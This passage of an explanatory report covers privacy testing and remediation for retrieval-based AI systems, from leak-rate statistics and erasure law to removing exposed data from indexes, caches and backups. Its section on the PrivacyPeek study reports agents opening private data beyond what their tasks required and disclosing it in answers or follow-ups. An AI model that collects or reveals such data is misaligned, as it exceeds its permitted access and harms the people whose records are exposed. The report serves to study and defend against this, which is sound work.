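or about 1%. A system that exposed the notes once in every hundred questions would still pass this test about one time in twenty. The shortcut of dividing three by the number of trials is called the rule of three. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 questions, which a script could ask overnight. If the script finds even one exposure, the library should fix the cause without waiting for a better estimate of the rate.

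Medical researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to also consider how thorough the detection methods were. If the library's script searches only for the marker, it won't flag an answer saying that Tobias Quell is behind on his rent, no matter how many questions it runs.

The 300 questions are also unlikely to be independent. If the library plants 30 records and asks about each in ten different ways, a filter that blocks a record once will probably block it most of the other times. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* deals with a similar problem, since many of the children in its trials had the treatment more than once. The researchers calculated the limit for three assumed levels of correlation. For the library, with ten questions per record and a correlation *ρ* between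 them, the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{300}{1+(10-1)\rho}$$

| Correlation | Effective number of trials | Highest plausible exposure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% |

Planting more records therefore helps more than rewording the same questions. The limit is also an average over everything the script tried, so the test could miss a serious fault that affects only volunteers if few of the questions came from a volunteer's account.

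A clean result applies only to the corpus, permissions and models that the library had on the day of the test. Suppose it adds 50 documents a week, and one in every 1,000 has the wrong access list. After 20 weeks, the chance that at least one faulty document has entered the corpus is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx63\%$$

and the original test couldn't have found any of these documents. The company that supplies the reader may also update it, and live web results change all the time. The library could leave the planted records in place and run a short test every night, then repeat the full test after any change to the model, the retriever or the access rules. Each new folder needs its own planted record.

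### What agents collect but don't repeat

Checking what reaches the reader is even more important for agents, because they choose what to open. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 tasks in 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and law, with synthetic records and no attackers. In one hospital task, the agent had to report two blood test results. It could request just those two fields or the patient's whole record, which included a national identity number and a home address.

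The tasks covered seven ways of collecting too much data, such as opening an unrelated file in the same folder or loading years of records to answer a question about today. The researchers decided beforehand what each task required and checked whether the agent's tools returned private data beyond that. After the agent finished, they disabled its tools and asked a follow-up question aimed at the private detail. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had disclosed it in either the original answer or the follow-up reply.

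The table shows seven of the ten agents. The figures for original answers are sums from the researchers' breakdown of outcomes.

| Model running the agent | Tasks completed | Unneeded private data collected | Disclosed in the original answer | Disclosed when asked afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 54% | 7% | 1% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 80% | 29% | 4% | 47% |
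| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 80% | 21% | 5% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 | 84% | 28% | 8% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86% | 21% | 6% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 52% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 48% | 19% | 52% |

Claude Sonnet 4 collected unneeded private data in about half of the tasks. In nearly two-thirds of those cases, its original answer disclosed none of the protected details, so testing only the answers would have missed them. The same was true of almost four-fifths of GPT-5.1's cases.

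Agents that completed more tasks tended to collect more data. But GPT-5.1 completed about as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and collected unneeded data less than half as often, so agents don't have to collect this much to be useful.

The last column is harder to interpret because the agents disclosed details more often than their tools had returned them. In an average of 13% of cases across all ten agents, the agent disclosed data with no earlier sign of having collected it. Zhang and colleagues don't identify the cause. Some of the questions were leading, such as whether any loan applicant had an unclear immigration status, so an agent might have guessed or inferred the answer. Testing with a marker that an agent can't guess avoids this ambiguity.

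The definition of unneeded data was also strict, since it included anything that would merely have helped confirm a result. A careful human assistant might open a second file for that reason. The agents also ran on older models, so the exact rates matter less than how much the tests of answers missed.

Telling agents to protect specific kinds of private data only partly reduced unneeded collection, from 21% to 12% for GPT-5.1 and from 48% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate stayed above half its original level for all five agents given this instruction. Seven of the ten agents disclosed details more often when the records contained a confidentiality warning, although only 44 cases had one and those cases weren't otherwise matched with the rest. An operator would do better to restrict which fields the tools can return.

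### What 72 papers proposed and tested

Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in retrieval systems, selected from 388 search results in July 2025. They identify five points where private information can leak: the stored documents, the index, the retrieved passages, the answer and the user's question. Operators can easily overlook the question. Somebody who asks about an eviction tells the system about their own case, which it may log or repeat in a later conversation.

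The researchers scored each safeguard for relevance and maturity. For relevance, a safeguard got two points for each paper that implemented it or gave it a section, one for each that discussed it, and half a point for each that only mentioned it. They then rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. Maturity is the average of three numbers: the share of papers that published code, the share that tested on more than one dataset, and the share that discussed the cost of deployment.

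Five papers, for example, proposed differential privacy for stored documents. Three implemented it and two only mentioned it, which gave seven points and a rescaled relevance of 0.50. One of the five published code, three used more than one dataset and none discussed costs, so the maturity score is

$$\frac{0.2+0.6+0}{3}\approx0.27$$

| Safeguard | Where it applies | Relevance | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
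| Anonymising text | Stored documents | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Access control | Index | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Running the model locally | Answer | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Checks on the output | Answer | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Synthetic text | Index | 0.12 | 0.67 |

The most widely proposed safeguards had little evidence behind them. Ten papers proposed anonymising stored documents. With three maturity criteria per paper, they met seven out of a possible 30. The eight papers that proposed access control met four out of a possible 24.

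A safeguard can work despite a low maturity score or fail despite a high one. Access control scores low mostly because researchers have rarely tested it in retrieval systems, although file systems have enforced access lists for decades. The high score for synthetic text rests on a single paper.

Bodea and colleagues found no experiments on safeguards used in sequence and very few tests on live systems, which is the more important gap for an operator. Huang, Zou and colleagues began to fill this gap by testing guards at four stages of a research agent, but their test dealt more with harmful requests and bad sources than with private files. An operator can run a version of the missing experiment on a test copy of its own system by switching off one safeguard at a time and checking whether the others keep the planted notes out of the answers.

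### Removing a passage everywhere

Suppose a stranger tells the library that its website has given out Maria Voss's mobile number. The library should first prevent further exposure by hiding the passage from public searches and adding the number to its suppression list. It can then look for every copy. Searching for the number works better than searching for the phone list's file name, because the number may also be in the handbook, an old email or a model-written summary.

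If nobody needs the text, the library should delete it from the source documents. If it deletes only the indexed copy, the next update will probably restore it. But staff still need this phone list, so the library should keep the original and correct its access list.

The operator has to remove the passage's embedding from the public index along with its text. According to *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell*, a guide from Bavaria's data protection commissioner (BayLfD), embeddings usually still count as personal data because a similarity search can reveal what the original text was about. Some indexes only mark an entry as deleted until the next rebuild, so the operator has to check when the data is erased. If the software also stored the start of the phone list with the passage before it, the operator has to delete that copy too.

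Caches, the temporary copies that software keeps for speed, can preserve text long after its owner has withdrawn it. The security company Lasso found that Microsoft's Copilot could still reach more than 20,000 GitHub code repositories through Bing's cache after their owners had deleted them or made them private. The copies exposed more than 300 passwords, keys and similar secrets. Lasso counted 16,290 affected organisations, according to the AI Incident Database.

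Lasso reported the problem in November 2024, and Microsoft restricted public access to the cache in January 2025. According to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories exposed via Microsoft Copilot*, Microsoft had rated the problem low severity. Lasso's co-founder advised the owners to replace their keys, which is sensible because deleting a copy doesn't protect a key that somebody has already read.

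Logs and stored answers need the same attention. Bodea and colleagues warn that a system may retrieve a stored answer for a later question, possibly from another user. The library needs a record to investigate the exposure, but that record shouldn't become another copy of the number. If the log stores passage codes instead of the text, staff can still trace an answer to its source, and the code reveals nothing once the passage has been removed. Evidence that includes the number belongs in a restricted file with a deletion date.

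Backups are harder to edit. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a report by the board of Europe's data protection authorities, says that changing them isn't always advisable. An operator that leaves its backups unchanged should keep a list of deletions and repeat them whenever it restores a backup. Otherwise, restoring one after a ransomware attack could put Voss's number back on the website.

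The library also has to stop its software from collecting the passage again. It can block the original address and check new documents against a code computed from the old one, but a copy with even one character changed would have a different code. Checking new passages for the number itself would catch an edited copy.

The library should tell Voss what was exposed, for how long and, if this was logged, how many people received it. She can then decide whether to change her number. If the library has sent the list to other organisations, it should tell them too. European law requires organisations to report serious breaches to the data protection authority, and to inform the people affected if the risk to them is high.

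Finally, the library repeats the question that caused the exposure, tries new wordings, and asks about other people on the list. If only Voss's number has disappeared, the library hasn't fixed the underlying problem, and her colleagues are still exposed.

### The right to erasure and its limits

Voss may also have a legal right to have her data deleted. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people this right on any of six grounds:

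- The organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data.
- The person successfully objects to its use, or objects to direct marketing.
- The organisation has used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires deletion.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

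An organisation can refuse a request to erase personal data if it needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or official task, public health, archiving or research in the public interest, or legal claims. It normally has one month to respond and can take up to two more if it tells the person about the delay.

Voss probably can't make the library delete her number from the staff list while she is on the emergency rota. She has a much stronger case for having it removed from the public index, and for having it deleted altogether once she leaves. A clinic with a legal duty to keep a patient's record can refuse to erase it, but that duty doesn't necessarily justify letting a question-answering system search it. When an organisation lawfully refuses to erase data, the EDPB recommends restricting its use or keeping it in a separate system.

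In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. The authorities rated overall compliance as "average", and half raised concerns about backups. Several found organisations that had only masked part of the data or replaced names with codes, which doesn't meet the legal standard for deletion. An operator that has masked a name in its corpus may therefore still have to remove the passage. Each authority chose whom to contact, so these findings are better evidence of common mistakes than of how many organisations make them.

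The right to have information removed covers only information about an identifiable person. A forum post that insults everyone in an evening class may not give any one student that right, although the library can still delete the post. The freedom of expression exception can also protect a newspaper article that names someone, but the newspaper must weigh that person's interests against the public's. The authorities found that some publishers refused requests without documenting that they had weighed these interests.

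### Official guidance on retrieval systems

The DSK, the conference of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, applied these rules directly to retrieval systems in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). The guidance describes easy deletion as an advantage of this design and notes that operators can apply ordinary retention periods to both the documents and the index. People's rights also cover personal data in questions and answers.

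Information that the reader model has memorised is harder to deal with, and the DSK describes enforcing people's rights inside language models as a largely unsolved problem. In a case like that of Fernando, the Spanish engineer, a company may have no passage to delete and would have to rely on a suppression list.

The guidance requires operators to check regularly that their documents are accurate, current and complete, and to remove personal data that the system doesn't need. Employees who use the system for several purposes should have a separate role for each, so that an adviser who also handles payroll can't search both sets of files at once. The Bavarian guide adds that Word and PDF files often carry their author's name in hidden data, which a redaction filter could miss.

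The DSK is much stricter about the open web. An operator that connects outside sources must check that it can use them lawfully and that they are suitable and accurate, and the DSK says web search usually fails these requirements. This is a serious problem for systems that search live pages nobody has reviewed. But the guidance mostly covers systems that an organisation runs on its own computers with an index of embeddings, so it is less useful for commercial research agents or tools like GrepSeek that search raw files.

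American law relies more on separate rules for particular sectors and states. HIPAA, the health-privacy law, generally requires healthcare providers and insurers to use and disclose only the minimum necessary information from records, much like the standard Zhang and colleagues applied to their agents. This limit doesn't apply when a provider requests records to treat a patient. HIPAA also lets patients request corrections to their records but gives them no general right to have the records deleted.

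California lets residents ask many businesses to delete personal information collected from them. The law excludes much information that is already public, and it doesn't cover government bodies. If Voss worked for a public library in California, she couldn't use this law to get her number removed from the library's index and would have to rely on other laws or the library's policy.
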